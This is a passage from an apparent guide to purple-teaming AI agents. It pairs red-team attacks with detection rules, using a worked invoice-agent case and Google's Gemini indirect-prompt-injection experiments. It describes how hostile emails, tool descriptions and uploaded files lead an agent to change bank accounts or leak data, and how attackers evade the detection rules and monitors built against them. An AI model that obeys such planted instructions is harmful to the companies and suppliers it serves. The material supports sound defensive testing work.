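Guidance differs on where to run the attacks. The summary of CSA's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* calls for protected or isolated test environments, while tests under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) take place on live production systems. Testing on a copy of the system is safer, but the copy's logging may differ from production. The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. One compromise is to give the agent a dummy payment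 system but send its records to the company's real monitoring.

### Checking that the records arrive

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Without this check, a team can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. The same reasoning applies to telemetry, which the team can test by putting a harmless invoice with a unique supplier name through the agent and searching for that name in the monitoring system. The team should find the retrieved text, the tool call and the account used, and note how long each took to arrive.

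If a record is missing, the team should log the failure as a finding before fixing it. The AI Exchange also recommends testing that an agent under attack cannot suppress or change its own logs. The summary of the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* adds a test that uses personal, payment-card and health data to check that the logs do not leak the data and that investigators can still follow them.

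### Running the attacks and comparing the records

Because agents vary from run to run, the OWASP AI Exchange advises repeating each test and reporting how often an attack worked and how to reproduce it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) similarly warns that an attack success rate measured in one session may not recur, and suggests averaging over successive runs. It adds that attacks must suit the application, since a banking chatbot that resists questions about unrelated subjects may still be easy to trick about bank accounts.

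None of this advice settles how to divide a fixed number of runs between new variants and repeats, but the earlier correction for repeated runs helps somewhat. At a correlation of 0.5, running 40 variants five times each is equivalent to about 67 independent trials, while running 20 variants 10 times each is equivalent to about 36. Once a team has enough repeats to see that a result varies, it usually learns more by writing another variant.

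The team needs to record enough about each run to interpret it later. Again by inference, a reasonable entry would contain the time, the scenario and variant, the model version, the full prompt, the tools and their settings, the permissions, and whether the filters were on. The importance of tool settings is easy to underestimate. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso, which found that the "harness", the software around a model that lets it work as an agent, can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. If the red team uses an AI agent to generate attacks, it should record that agent's settings too.

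The two teams then compare records. The European Commission's regulation sets strict rules for this step. Within four weeks of the end of the covert phase, the testers must report the techniques they used, successful or not, and the paths they followed. The blue team must then list the actions it detected for each attack step in that report and supply the matching log entries. Any step without a match needs an explanation. In an open exercise on the invoice agent, the teams can make the same comparison a few minutes after each attack.

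Teams should record separately whether anything stopped the attack and whether anyone saw it. The AI Exchange allows a system to pass a test even if an attack succeeds, as long as the attack sets off an alert and the response is quick enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. By that standard, an invoice agent that obeys hostile instructions could pass because staff always cancel the payment in time. That judgement may be sound today, but it would no longer hold if the company cut its night shift. A report that gives only "pass" would not show that the result depends on staff cancelling payments in time.

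### Owners, deadlines and retests

AWS lists failing to track findings as a common mistake, because it creates work for the testers without improving security. Under the European Commission's regulation, EU financial firms must give their authority a plan that states the cause of each failure, the proposed repair, when it should be finished, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving the problem unfixed. The regulation does not require a retest after each repair, but OWASP recommends one.

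Each missed attack needs an owner who will turn it into a working detection, and who that should be depends on what failed. If the email connector passes hidden text to four agents, the team that maintains the connector should own the repair. Otherwise, four departments might write four different filters, or each wait for another to act. This suggests giving each finding two dates, one for the repair and one for retesting every agent that shares the faulty part.

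Agents also need new tests when they change. AWS recommends automated scans at each deployment and on a regular schedule, and the OWASP AI Exchange asks for a rerun at least before deployment. Srivastava and colleagues call for repeat testing especially when an application undergoes a structural revision. A more detailed set of triggers, which is mostly inference, might look like this:

| Change | What to test again |
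|---|---|
| New model or model version | The regression suite on every agent that uses the model |
| New tool | Attacks through that tool, after scoring the agent again |
| Wider permissions or a different account | Attacks that use the new access, after scoring the agent again |
| New source of outside content | Injections through that source, on the agent and on any agent that reads its output |
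| Rewritten prompt | The agent's own regression suite |
| Changed log format or detection rule | Attacks the rule used to catch, and a sample of harmless activity |

A small change can move an agent up a tier. The payroll agent scores 16 while it only answers questions. If the company gives it a tool for changing employees' bank details, its score for actions rises from 1 to 3 and its total to 24, which puts it in the top tier. It should then have a full exercise before the new tool goes live, even if its next scheduled exercise is months away.

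Some changes happen without a deployment. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, or another team may open a shared folder to outsiders. Scheduled tests help catch these changes. The company can also rerun a few fixed attacks each night and investigate when the results change.

### What people and automated tools each contribute

In a review, Srivastava and colleagues, who work for the technology company Infosys, write that manual red-teaming is slow and expensive, and that people may test inconsistently or overlook some lines of attack. Automated tools can run many more attacks and repeat them often. They cite a study in which automatically generated tests exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of tests. They add that, in practice, automation increases coverage but human oversight remains essential. AWS likewise recommends automated tools for common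 patterns and people for new scenarios that depend on how a company has connected its agents.

In the 12-agent portfolio, the team could use automation to rerun the regression suite on all 12 agents with little effort after a model update. A person would be more likely than an automated tool to find the route from a web page through a supplier's profile to a payment, because this requires knowing how the accounts department works. The team can then automate that attack and add it to the suite.

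Tools can also vary an attack by replacing words with synonyms, encoding the text or changing its format. The OWASP AI Exchange says this mainly tests attack detection. It treats resistance to these variations as weak evidence of security, because resistance shows only that an attacker would need to make some effort, and tools that automate the work are easy to get.

Automation introduces errors because a program has to decide whether each attack worked. Some successes are easy to identify, such as an outgoing email that contains a marker name, but a human or another model has to judge others. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 200 runs. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report 18 real successes and nine false ones, so the apparent success rate will be 13.5% instead of 10%. The team should therefore check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

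A real attacker might send only one hostile email, but a tool that sends 1,000 in an hour may set off an alarm about email volume. The blue team would then appear to have detected attacks that it would normally miss. The red team can avoid this by spreading the attacks out and mixing them with ordinary work. It also has to match the tool's timestamps with the alerts so that the blue team can tell which attacks it detected.

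Automated tools for attacking agents are still under evaluation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes hands-on tests of how well PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit, supports attacks on agents and where it has gaps. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) treats manual, automated and agent-driven attacks as separate methods that a team can combine.

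### What the rules require

The EU's financial rules are the only part of this guidance with legal force. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain firms to undergo attack tests, and a European Commission regulation sets out how. The regulation covers the most important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and some insurers and trading venues. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risk does not justify a test. The regulation follows the method of TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for such tests.

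Article 12 of the regulation requires the blue team and the testers to replay their actions within 10 weeks of the end of the covert phase. The organisers must also hold a purple-team exercise on topics that both teams choose, drawing on weaknesses from the test and, where relevant, on anything the testers could not try. The regulation sets the 10-week deadline for the replay, and the ECB applies it to the exercise as well. These requirements are stricter than the ECB's earlier practices, published in *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices*, which were voluntary. In August 2022, firms and authorities wanted guidance after more than 75 tests, according to the ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022).

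However, under the ECB's guidance, the exercise can be a tabletop discussion or attacks on live systems. A bank could apparently meet the requirement by talking through an alternative attack, without checking whether any new alert fires. The replay covers what happened in the covert test, but a firm that wants to measure its detections has to choose attacks on live systems.

The rules could still apply to AI agents. They define a test's scope by the firm's critical functions and the systems that support them, so an agent that processes payments might be in scope. The firm must choose at least three attack scenarios, one of which may involve a forward-looking and possibly fictional threat, and a bank could use that one for an attack on its agents. But these tests happen only about once every three years, and a bank may replace the model behind an agent several times in between, so it would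 also need its own exercises.

AWS and OWASP only make recommendations. AWS lists purple-team sessions as a step in each assessment cycle. In these sessions, the teams update alarms, filters and response instructions. AWS rates the risk of neglecting the whole practice as "medium". OWASP puts less emphasis on joint sessions, but the essential techniques in its 2025 guide include an organisation's ability to detect and respond, according to Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*. Graylog's *What is the OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI* summarises the advice in OWASP's agentic Top 10 as logging agents' activity, raising alerts on deviations and periodically simulating attempts to change an agent's goals.

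The new OWASP manual comes closest to the purple-team approach. NeuralTrust describes the manual's final phase, in which testers pair every confirmed attack with a detection and store the attack as a regression test. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists the manual as version 1.0, but NeuralTrust wrote in July 2026 that it was a draft open for public comment.

NIST's 2008 testing guide is much older than today's agents and gives only general help. NIST has hosted a talk on OWASP's work by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agentic Top 10. The talk shows that NIST has some interest in the subject, but it does not make OWASP's lists NIST requirements.

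### How little evidence there is for the procedure

AWS gives no evidence that companies that follow its advice detect more attacks than those that don't. The ECB says its guidance draws on many earlier tests, but it gives no measurements of how much the purple-team phase improved detection. Neither compares joint exercises with the cheaper alternative of sending the blue team a written report.

Many of the people who recommend more testing also sell it. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but it makes independent evidence more desirable. AWS recommends its own products for several steps. NeuralTrust helped to write the manual that includes one of its own attack techniques in the appendix. In its March 2026 announcement, OWASP noted that larger security companies had bought five former sponsors of its AI project, and presented this as a sign of the project's influence on the market.

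AWS suggests that a company can demonstrate the value of its programme by tracking detection times and response quality from one cycle to the next. These measures would show whether the repairs worked on the attacks in the library, but not whether the blue team had become better at catching other attacks, because both teams know the library by the second cycle. To test this, a company could hold back some scenarios until after the repairs.

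Parts of the procedure need little experimental support. Checking the telemetry first makes sense because detections can't use records the company never kept, and the case for repeated runs follows from probability. It is harder to know how often to run exercises, which scoring formula to use and how much it helps to put both teams in one room. A company with several hundred agents could study these questions by randomly choosing which agents get purple-team exercises and then having an outside team attack all of them. It would need to assign agents in groups that share no connectors or detections with each other, because otherwise a repair prompted by one agent's exercise would also protect agents in the comparison group.

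## Turning an attack that went unseen into a detection that works

Suppose the company lets its invoice agent update supplier records so that staff no longer have to retype new addresses and phone numbers. In a purple-team exercise, the red team sends an email from a test supplier's account, asking for payment to a different bank. The agent changes the bank account on the supplier's record and prepares the payment. The approver checks the payment against the record, finds that they match and approves it. The money goes to an account that the company set up for the exercise, and no alert fires.

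The company already had a rule that compares the account on each payment with the one on file. The rule raised no alert because the agent had changed the file first. It worked as intended, but an engineer in a hurry might think it was broken and start adjusting it. Before anyone fixes anything, the two teams need to find the point at which the defenders could no longer see the attack.

### Five causes of a miss

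An attack can go unseen for five reasons, and each needs a different repair, usually from a different person.

| Cause | What the team would find after the invoice attack | Repair | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | No log shows the change of bank account, or the log omits a detail that matters | Make the system log it | Developers of the agent or the payment system |
| Recorded but not collected | The change is in the payment system's own log, which never reaches the monitoring system | Forward the log | Data engineer |
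| Collected, but no detection | A search of the monitoring system finds the change, but no rule looks for it | Write a detection | Detection engineer |
| Detection did not fire | A rule for changed bank accounts exists, but someone switched it off or it reads the wrong field | Repair the rule and test it | Detection engineer, often with the data engineer |
| Alert fired, but nobody acted | The alert is in the queue, unread or closed as a false alarm | Clearer instructions for analysts, or fewer false alarms | Head of the team that reviews alerts |

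The roles come partly from *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), by the security company SpecterOps. It divides defensive work into five stages, from collecting records to repairing the damage, and assigns a role to each. In a small company, one person may fill several roles.

An agent's log can leave out the important detail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, gives the example of a log that shows an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but may not show whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Ordinary security logs have similar gaps. A practitioner writing for SANS describes an analyst who searched web-traffic logs for file hashes, which those logs never contain, because nobody had checked that the logs held the data the search needed.

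Defenders often mistake a record of an attack for a detection. According to SpecterOps, when a red team explains its attack afterwards, someone on the blue team commonly looks through the logs and says "yea we saw that", even though the company had only logged the attack and had no rule to detect it.

Existing detection rules may also be unable to fire. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports that the security vendor CardinalOps found an average of 13% of companies' detection rules could never trigger, because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing fields. Such faults are hard to spot by reading the rule. CPO Magazine's *Why Purple Teaming Is Becoming the Operating Model for Cyber Defense* gives the example of a tidy, fully documented rule that omits one range of internal network addresses. TrustedSec lists finding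 logging and parsing faults as an additional benefit of its purple-team exercises.

When an alert fires and nobody acts on it, adding another rule may not help, because the analyst may dismiss the new alert too. SpecterOps describes red-team exercises in which the defenders seemed to have missed a theft of encrypted login tickets. An alert had fired, but the analyst didn't know the technique well enough to tell it from normal activity and marked the alert as a false alarm. SpecterOps recommends documenting each alert's purpose and how to check it.

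The blue team should therefore search its closed alerts before accepting that no alert fired. In the invoice case, it finds none. It then searches the monitoring system and finds the agent's call to the payment system, with the old and new account numbers. No rule looks for changes to supplier records, so the main cause is the third one in the table. The log also doesn't show where the agent got the new account number, which is the first cause. The finding needs two owners, and the company should close it only when both have finished.

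Nobody seems to have counted how often each cause applies to attacks on agents. For ordinary computer attacks, eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* reports figures from Picus, which sells attack simulations. Its customers' systems logged 58% of simulated attacks and raised alerts for 14%. If every attack that raised an alert was also logged, about 42% left no log and 44% left a log but raised no alert. Collecting more data after every miss would therefore have fixed about half of the misses.

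### Why the rule should ignore the email's wording

The quickest detection to write would search incoming emails for the red team's phrases about a new bank account. It would catch the same email next time, but an attacker could avoid it by rewording the request.

David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) is a widely used ranking of the clues that defenders look for, ordered by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can detect and block them. File hashes are at the bottom, because changing one bit of a file gives it a completely different hash. Network addresses come next, and then domain names, which are a little harder to replace because someone has to register and host them. Above them are traces that an attacker's software leaves on a network or computer, and then the software itself, which takes time to replace. The attacker's behaviour is at the top, because an attacker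 who can no longer use a technique has to learn a new one. Bianco was writing shortly after the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group, and he complained that defenders were busy with the report's long list of domain names and neglected its data on how the group's more than 40 tools behaved.

Bianco argued from experience and gave no measurements. His reasoning seems to apply to attacks on agents, although he wrote long before such attacks existed. The wording of a hostile email belongs near the bottom of the pyramid, since anyone with a language model can produce 100 versions in minutes. The sender's address is only slightly harder to change. But an attacker who wants the supplier's money has to get an account number into the payment system, and a rule can check for that.

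MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has turned the pyramid into a scoring method called Summiting the Pyramid. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* has five levels, from "ephemeral values" such as file names at level 1 to behaviour that a technique can't do without at level 5. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend building a detection in three steps, which also work for the invoice attack:

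1. Find observable events that occur however the attacker carries out the technique. Whatever the email said, the agent changed the bank account on a supplier's record.
2. From those events, choose the ones most specific to attacks. Honest suppliers change banks too, so the rule should look for changes that came from outside content and that no employee requested.
3. Exclude known harmless cases, using only details that an attacker would find hard to alter. A record that an employee phoned the supplier is suitable if the agent can't write to it. "The sender is a known supplier" is not, because an attacker may have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

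Adding a condition that the email must mention a bank could reduce false alarms, but an attacker could then escape the invoice rule by not mentioning one. An example from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has the same weakness. A rule looks for a particular program by its file name and by the commands it accepts. The commands score level 2, because an attacker would have to rewrite the program to change them, but the file name scores only level 1. Since the rule requires both, the whole rule scores level 1, and an attacker can escape it by renaming the file.

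Behavioural rules also tend to raise more false alarms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines precision as the share of a rule's matches that are malicious, and notes that it is high for clues such as file hashes but harder to achieve further up the pyramid. A rule about bank accounts will sometimes fire on legitimate changes, whereas a hash of the hostile invoice would almost never match a legitimate one.

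### Writing the rule

The company's log doesn't show where the agent got the new account number. The first version of the rule works around this by searching for the number in whatever the agent had read:

```
for each call that changes the bank account on a supplier's record:

    new_account = the account number in the call

    outside   = new_account appears in an email, attachment, web page
                or tool result that the agent read during this task
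    requested = an employee's instruction for this task asked for
                a change to this supplier's bank account
    confirmed = the phone register shows that an employee rang this
                supplier on its old number and checked new_account

    if outside and not requested and not confirmed:
        raise an alert with the source text, both account numbers
        and any payments waiting for this supplier
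```

A scheduled instruction to process the morning's invoices doesn't count as a request to change a bank account. The rule should take the employee's instruction from the system's own records, because an agent that has followed instructions in a hostile email may wrongly report that a user asked for the change. CPO Magazine's article gives the same advice for testing AI tools that investigate alerts: "grade from telemetry, never from self-report."

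The alert includes the waiting payments so that the analyst can tell how urgent it is, and the source text so that the analyst can find other suppliers' records that the same sender may have affected.

The company can run such a rule after the change or just before it. In January, Microsoft (2026) described a product that checks each step before an agent carries it out. The agent's software sends a security service the planned action and its details, the results of earlier steps, and the email that started the task. The service then allows or blocks the action. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an email to an invoice mailbox contains hidden instructions to search company files for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. The service blocks the search and sends the security team a low-priority alert. Microsoft wrote the scenario to illustrate its product and gives no detection or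 false-alarm rates.

### Testing it on attacks the engineer has not seen

Before the engineer starts work, the red team prepares 40 variants of the attack. It gives the engineer 20 and holds back the other 20, which use different languages, hide the instruction in different places and make the agent change the account in different ways. The team then runs the new rule for four weeks, recording what it would have flagged but sending no alerts. During that time the agent completes 20,000 harmless sessions, of which 80 involve a legitimate change of bank account. For comparison, the team tests a rule that looks for suspicious wording. All the figures are invented.

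| Rule | Detected, of 20 variants the engineer saw | Detected, of 20 held-out variants | False alarms in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording | 19 | 8 | 140 |
| Behaviour, first version | 20 | 15 | 14 |

The two rules look almost equally good on the variants the engineer had seen, but the held-out variants show that the wording rule mostly matches the red team's phrasing. It also fires whenever an honest supplier writes about its bank account, even if the agent changes nothing.

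Elastic (2025), a security software company, wrote a rule that detects attacks on a Linux printing service by looking for the service starting a command shell. The rule caught all 33 of Elastic's own attempts. That is a good sign for a behavioural rule, but the team had studied its simulated attacks to write the rule, so the result is closer to the table's first column of results than to the second.

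The five held-out variants that the behavioural rule missed are more useful to the engineer than the 15 it caught. In three of them, the agent rewrote the account number in international format, so it no longer matched the number in the email. In another, the agent created a second record for the supplier instead of changing the existing one.

The fifth variant put the hostile instruction in a tool's description. Agents read these descriptions to learn how to use their tools, but the rule didn't treat them as outside content. Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack in June. In its scenario, a finance team connects an invoice agent to an outside service that checks bank details. Someone changes the service's description to include hidden instructions, and the agent starts sending summaries of unpaid invoices to the service. Each action is within the agent's normal behaviour, and Microsoft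 warns that "no alert may fire" under default settings.

The engineer could add each of these cases to the list of outside sources, but attackers would probably find another. A better second version reverses the assumption and treats an account number as suspicious unless there is good evidence for it:

```
for each call that creates a supplier's record
or changes the bank account on one:

    typed     = an employee entered new_account in the instruction
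    confirmed = as before

    if not typed and not confirmed:
        raise an alert, with the source text if the log can supply it
```

This version is still meant to catch changes prompted by outside content, but it no longer depends on proving where the number came from. It catches all 20 held-out variants, but these no longer count as unseen because the engineer used the misses to improve the rule. The red team therefore asks colleagues who haven't seen either version of the rule to write 20 more, and the rule catches 18. In the other two, the agent uploaded a file that updated many suppliers at once, which the payment system logs as a single event without account numbers.

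When the team replays the same four weeks, the second version raises 22 false alarms instead of 14. In 16 of the 22 cases, staff had phoned the supplier but hadn't recorded the call. Once they start using the register, about six false alarms should remain every four weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on who has to read them. SpecterOps' *Detection Spectrum* (2020) contrasts a two-person IT team, which probably can't handle detections with many false alarms, with a 30-person security team that can risk broader ones. Either team could manage six in four weeks, but every rule adds to the same queue, and 50 rules with six false alarms each might be too many.

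The team should investigate all 22 alerts before calling them false positives. An attacker may already have been using the same technique, and tuning the rule to ignore that activity would hide the attack the rule was meant to find.

### Letting the attackers try again

In the next test, the red team learns exactly how the rule works and has two days to get past it. The team looks at the exclusions first and notices that staff sometimes paste a supplier's whole email into their instruction and ask the agent to deal with it. If that email contains an attacker's account number, the rule treats the number as one that an employee entered. The third step that Adams and colleagues recommend should have prevented this, because the exclusion relied on text that an attacker can supply. The engineer changes the rule to accept only numbers that an employee enters in a separate form.

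They also try sending 30 harmless requests to change bank accounts in one afternoon, so that the real attack is one alert among many. The rule fires every time, but the analyst stops checking after the twelfth alert, so changing the rule's conditions won't help. The team could group alerts that arrive close together, or have the payment system hold all payments to recently changed accounts until someone has checked them.

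A retest against attackers who know the rule tests a detection harder than most real attacks would, since few outsiders know the rule. But real attackers can learn it by trial and error, and former employees may know a good deal about a company's controls.

### Keeping the case as a regression test

The team then adds the email to the regression suite, along with the starting state of the supplier's record, the variants and the expected results. It also helps to store a harmless counterpart for each attack, such as an honest supplier's change that an employee has confirmed, because otherwise a rule that fires on everything would pass the suite. AWS recommends keeping scenarios and results in versioned storage so that a team can see when a result changed.

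The suite should test the agent and the detection separately. Suppose the company installs a newer model that ignores the hostile email. The agent doesn't change any bank account, so no alert fires, and the team can't tell whether the rule still works. An update to the log format could have broken it months earlier. One solution is to add a test that makes the same call to a copy of the payment system without going through the model. If the call produces no alert, the rule or its data has failed.

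SCYTHE advertises a set of 140 detection rules that works on this principle. The set pairs rules with small programs that carry out the attacks, and a rule passes only if it fires on a real run of the attack, not on simulated data. Automatic checks keep untested or broken rules out of live use.

A rule also needs retesting when someone edits it. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied how two large public collections of rules changed over time, and describe analysts repeatedly refining rules to balance how much they detect against how many alerts they raise. Each attempt to reduce false alarms could make a rule miss the original attack again. For example, an analyst tired of alerts about one large supplier might exclude it from the invoice rule, and the regression suite would reveal the problem only if one of its attacks used that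 supplier.

### When a detection is the wrong repair

The miss may also be a permissions problem, though so far the team has treated it as a gap in monitoring. The invoice agent had permission to change bank accounts, which it perhaps never needed, since the company wanted it to update addresses and phone numbers. If the payment system can grant permission for those fields alone, removing the rest prevents the attack whatever the email says. The case for blocking uploads of supplier data files is even clearer, because the agent has no reason to make them and the red team's two successful variants show that the rule can't detect them.

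Removing a permission also makes detection easier. Once the agent is no longer allowed to change a bank account, any attempt to do so is suspicious, and a rule that alerts on refused attempts should produce very few false alarms. Using the restriction and the rule together lets the company block the attack and know that it was attempted.

Another reason to prefer prevention is that an analyst may read an alert too late to stop the attack. If payments leave at 4 pm and an analyst usually reads alerts within two hours, an attack at 3 pm will often succeed even if the rule fires immediately. The company could still respond to the alert by calling its bank and looking for other victims.

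If the agent does need to change bank accounts, the company can require an employee to confirm each change by phone. The 80 honest changes in four weeks come to about four per working day. At 10 minutes per call, confirming them takes about 40 minutes a day, which is a small burden compared with a stolen payment. The employee should call a number that was on file before the email arrived. The original attack also got past a human approver, who saw only the changed record, so the approval screen should show the old account and the date of the change. Confirmation would be a poor choice for something the agent does 1,000 times a day, because people would soon approve everything without checking.

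Microsoft's June article recommends both kinds of restriction, advising companies to enable only the tools an agent needs and to require human approval for actions such as access to financial data. It also recommends limiting how much an agent may do on its own, because even an agent with few permissions can cause harm if it has too much autonomy. A February table from Microsoft (2026) pairs risks with searches and restrictions. For agents that could leak data by email, it suggests a search for agents that send mail to outside addresses and a restriction that disables specific actions.

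Retraining the model on successful attacks is a broader repair. It may help against attacks through tools that nobody has thought to monitor, and every agent that uses the model could benefit. However, a company that rents its model from a supplier may be unable to retrain it, and even if retraining makes attacks succeed less often, some will still work. Retraining makes most sense when the same kind of instruction succeeds against many agents. If the problem is a single unnecessary permission, removing it is easier than retraining the model.

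For some techniques, a useful detection may not exist. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues compared the rules of three commercial security products in October 2022 and found that 53 of ATT&CK's 191 techniques had no rule in any of them. They read the descriptions of these techniques and found several reasons. Detecting some would cause too many false alarms, some took place on systems the products didn't monitor, and others required knowledge of the customer's business. A company can solve the last problem itself because its staff know things a security vendor doesn't, such as how the accounts department is normally told about a supplier's new bank account.

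In the invoice case, the company decides to let the agent propose new bank accounts but not save them. An employee now phones the supplier before saving the change. The company also removes the upload tool, keeps the second version of the rule as a backup and adds an alert for refused attempts. The finding can be closed once the developers have made both changes, the red team has failed to get a payment through, an analyst has received the alerts and acted on them, and the attack is in the regression suite.

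### Measuring progress without fooling oneself

After several rounds, managers will want to know whether monitoring has improved. Four measures are common or useful, but a team can improve its score on each without catching more attacks.

The time to detect an attack should run from the harmful action, here the change of bank account, until someone acts on the alert. A team can make this time look shorter by starting the clock at the alert or by repeating attacks its analysts already know. The average can also fall when detection gets worse, because it leaves out missed attacks. Suppose a company faces 10 attacks in spring, detects six after an hour each and two after three days, and misses two. The average for the detected attacks is almost 19 hours. In autumn it detects the same six after an hour each but misses the other four, and the average falls to one hour. The share of all attacks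 that someone acted on within an hour is a safer measure, because it stays at six out of 10 in both seasons.

The false-alarm rate depends on what the team divides by. The six remaining false alarms are 0.03% of the agent's 20,000 harmless sessions, but 7.5% of the 80 honest changes of bank account. The first rate helps to predict the total workload, and the second shows how often the rule will trouble staff who handle a real change. Neither means much without the detection rate on held-out attacks, because a team can easily reduce false alarms by switching off rules or raising their thresholds. Cunningham (2026), who works on MITRE's guidance for actions that could be either harmless or malicious, similarly suggests tracking false alarms, analysts' workload and missed detections together.

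A team can also count the repairs that pass a retest. Suppose an exercise finds 20 missed attacks. The company repairs its detection for 12 of them, the red team retests 10 of those, and nine now raise an alert that someone acts on. The team could report that it succeeded on 90% of the repairs it retested, 75% of all repairs or 45% of the original misses. The last figure is the hardest to inflate by leaving difficult cases unrepaired. But it will still be too high if the red team retests with the same email each time, so at least some retests should use new variants.

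Coverage, the percentage of known techniques for which a company has detections, is probably the easiest measure to abuse. Companies often show it on a chart of ATT&CK, with covered techniques in green. In slides about the study of commercial products, Virkud (2024) explains that "90% coverage" means at least one rule for 90% of the techniques. That rule may detect only one of many ways to carry out the technique. An engineer can therefore raise coverage by writing one narrow rule for each easy technique or by giving an existing rule another label.

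In the full study, the three products had rules for 48% to 55% of the techniques. Coverage fell to 25% or 26% when Virkud and colleagues left out rules that the products rated as low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to prioritise. The products also labelled the same threats with different but equally valid techniques. A company that bought another product could therefore raise its coverage without detecting any more of the threats it faces. The researchers conclude that coverage is a poor measure of what a product can detect. Their data concerns ordinary computers and is four years old, so the percentages may have changed.

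Pressure to report coverage makes these problems worse. Guidance from the Western Australian government's SOC, *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, says that vendors should report their detection coverage every month. A vendor with a poor figure can improve it much faster by relabelling rules than by testing them. CardinalOps found that, on average, 13% of a company's rules can never fire, but those rules may still count towards the coverage it reports.

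*Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), written for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, proposes a stricter way to count detection coverage. The count starts with a list of the distinct ways to carry out each technique. If there are eight and a company's rules detect two, the company reports 2/8. Separate scores measure how easily an attacker could evade the rules and how well the rules distinguish attacks from normal activity. MITRE has built a free calculator for this. The Center's case study, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, applied the approach to 144 public rules for Windows and found that technique labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is.

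The calculator's log data comes from Windows, so a company would have to make its own list for agents. For the invoice attack, the list might include changing a supplier's record, creating a new record, uploading a file of changes and putting a different account directly on a payment. Before the company removed the upload tool, its rules detected three of these four methods. A score of 3/4 is more informative than a green box labelled "prompt injection", but it still depends on who writes the list. If the defenders had written it before the second set of held-out variants, they would probably have left out the file upload and reported 3/3.

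## Controlled experiments on defences built from red-team attacks

A company that has collected hundreds of successful attacks can use them to write detection rules, retrain the model, or give an automated monitor examples of what to look for. Researchers have tested the last two uses in controlled experiments, running agents on the same tasks with and without the defence. Most of these experiments measure whether attacks still succeed, and few measure whether anyone would detect them.

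Some of this research uses "purple-teaming" more narrowly than security teams do. The term appears in the title of a 2024 paper by Zhou, Li and colleagues, *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for pairing an automated red team with adversarial training. The blue team in this sense is a training program rather than people who read telemetry and answer alerts.

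### Retraining Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested and hardened its Gemini models. In a typical test, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a passport number, and the user asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to pass the number on. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls its email or calendar tool correctly with the number included. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same hidden text has to work across 500 unseen conversations.

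Automated programs wrote the attacks. Each tried a text on the model, revised it based on the result, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three programs found a text that worked in more than 70% of the test conversations, regardless of the tool or type of private data. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time. They first tested each defence with fixed attacks, which the attack programs had tuned on the undefended model, and then let the programs tune new attacks against it. One defence, called spotlighting, puts markers throughout the outside text and tells the model not to trust instructions between them. One program's success rate against spotlighting was 18% with fixed attacks and 82% with adapted ones. Defences that work against fixed attacks often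 work less well once attackers adapt to them. However, adapted attacks did worse than fixed ones in eight of the 24 combinations of program and defence, possibly because the defended model gave the programs a poor signal to learn from.

Two of the defences held up well. A reminder not to reveal private information, placed after the outside text, kept the success rate of every adapted attack to 10.8% or less. The other defence was a separate model that judged whether the agent's output made sense given the user's request. It was not given the outside text, so the attacker had no direct way to influence it, and no attack program got past it more than 3% of the time. Like the invoice rule that looks for changed bank accounts, it judges what the agent does, regardless of the attacker's wording. Shi and colleagues warn that both defences probably fit their simple test too closely, since each attack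 needed only one extra tool call.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated many varied conversations and inserted thousands of successful attacks into them. For each attack, they produced a response in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user asked. They trained the model on these responses, then added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The attacks in the training data used the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training generalised to attacks that use a different tool.

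| Attack program | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which searches through rewordings in ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in which one model writes attacks and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random-looking strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

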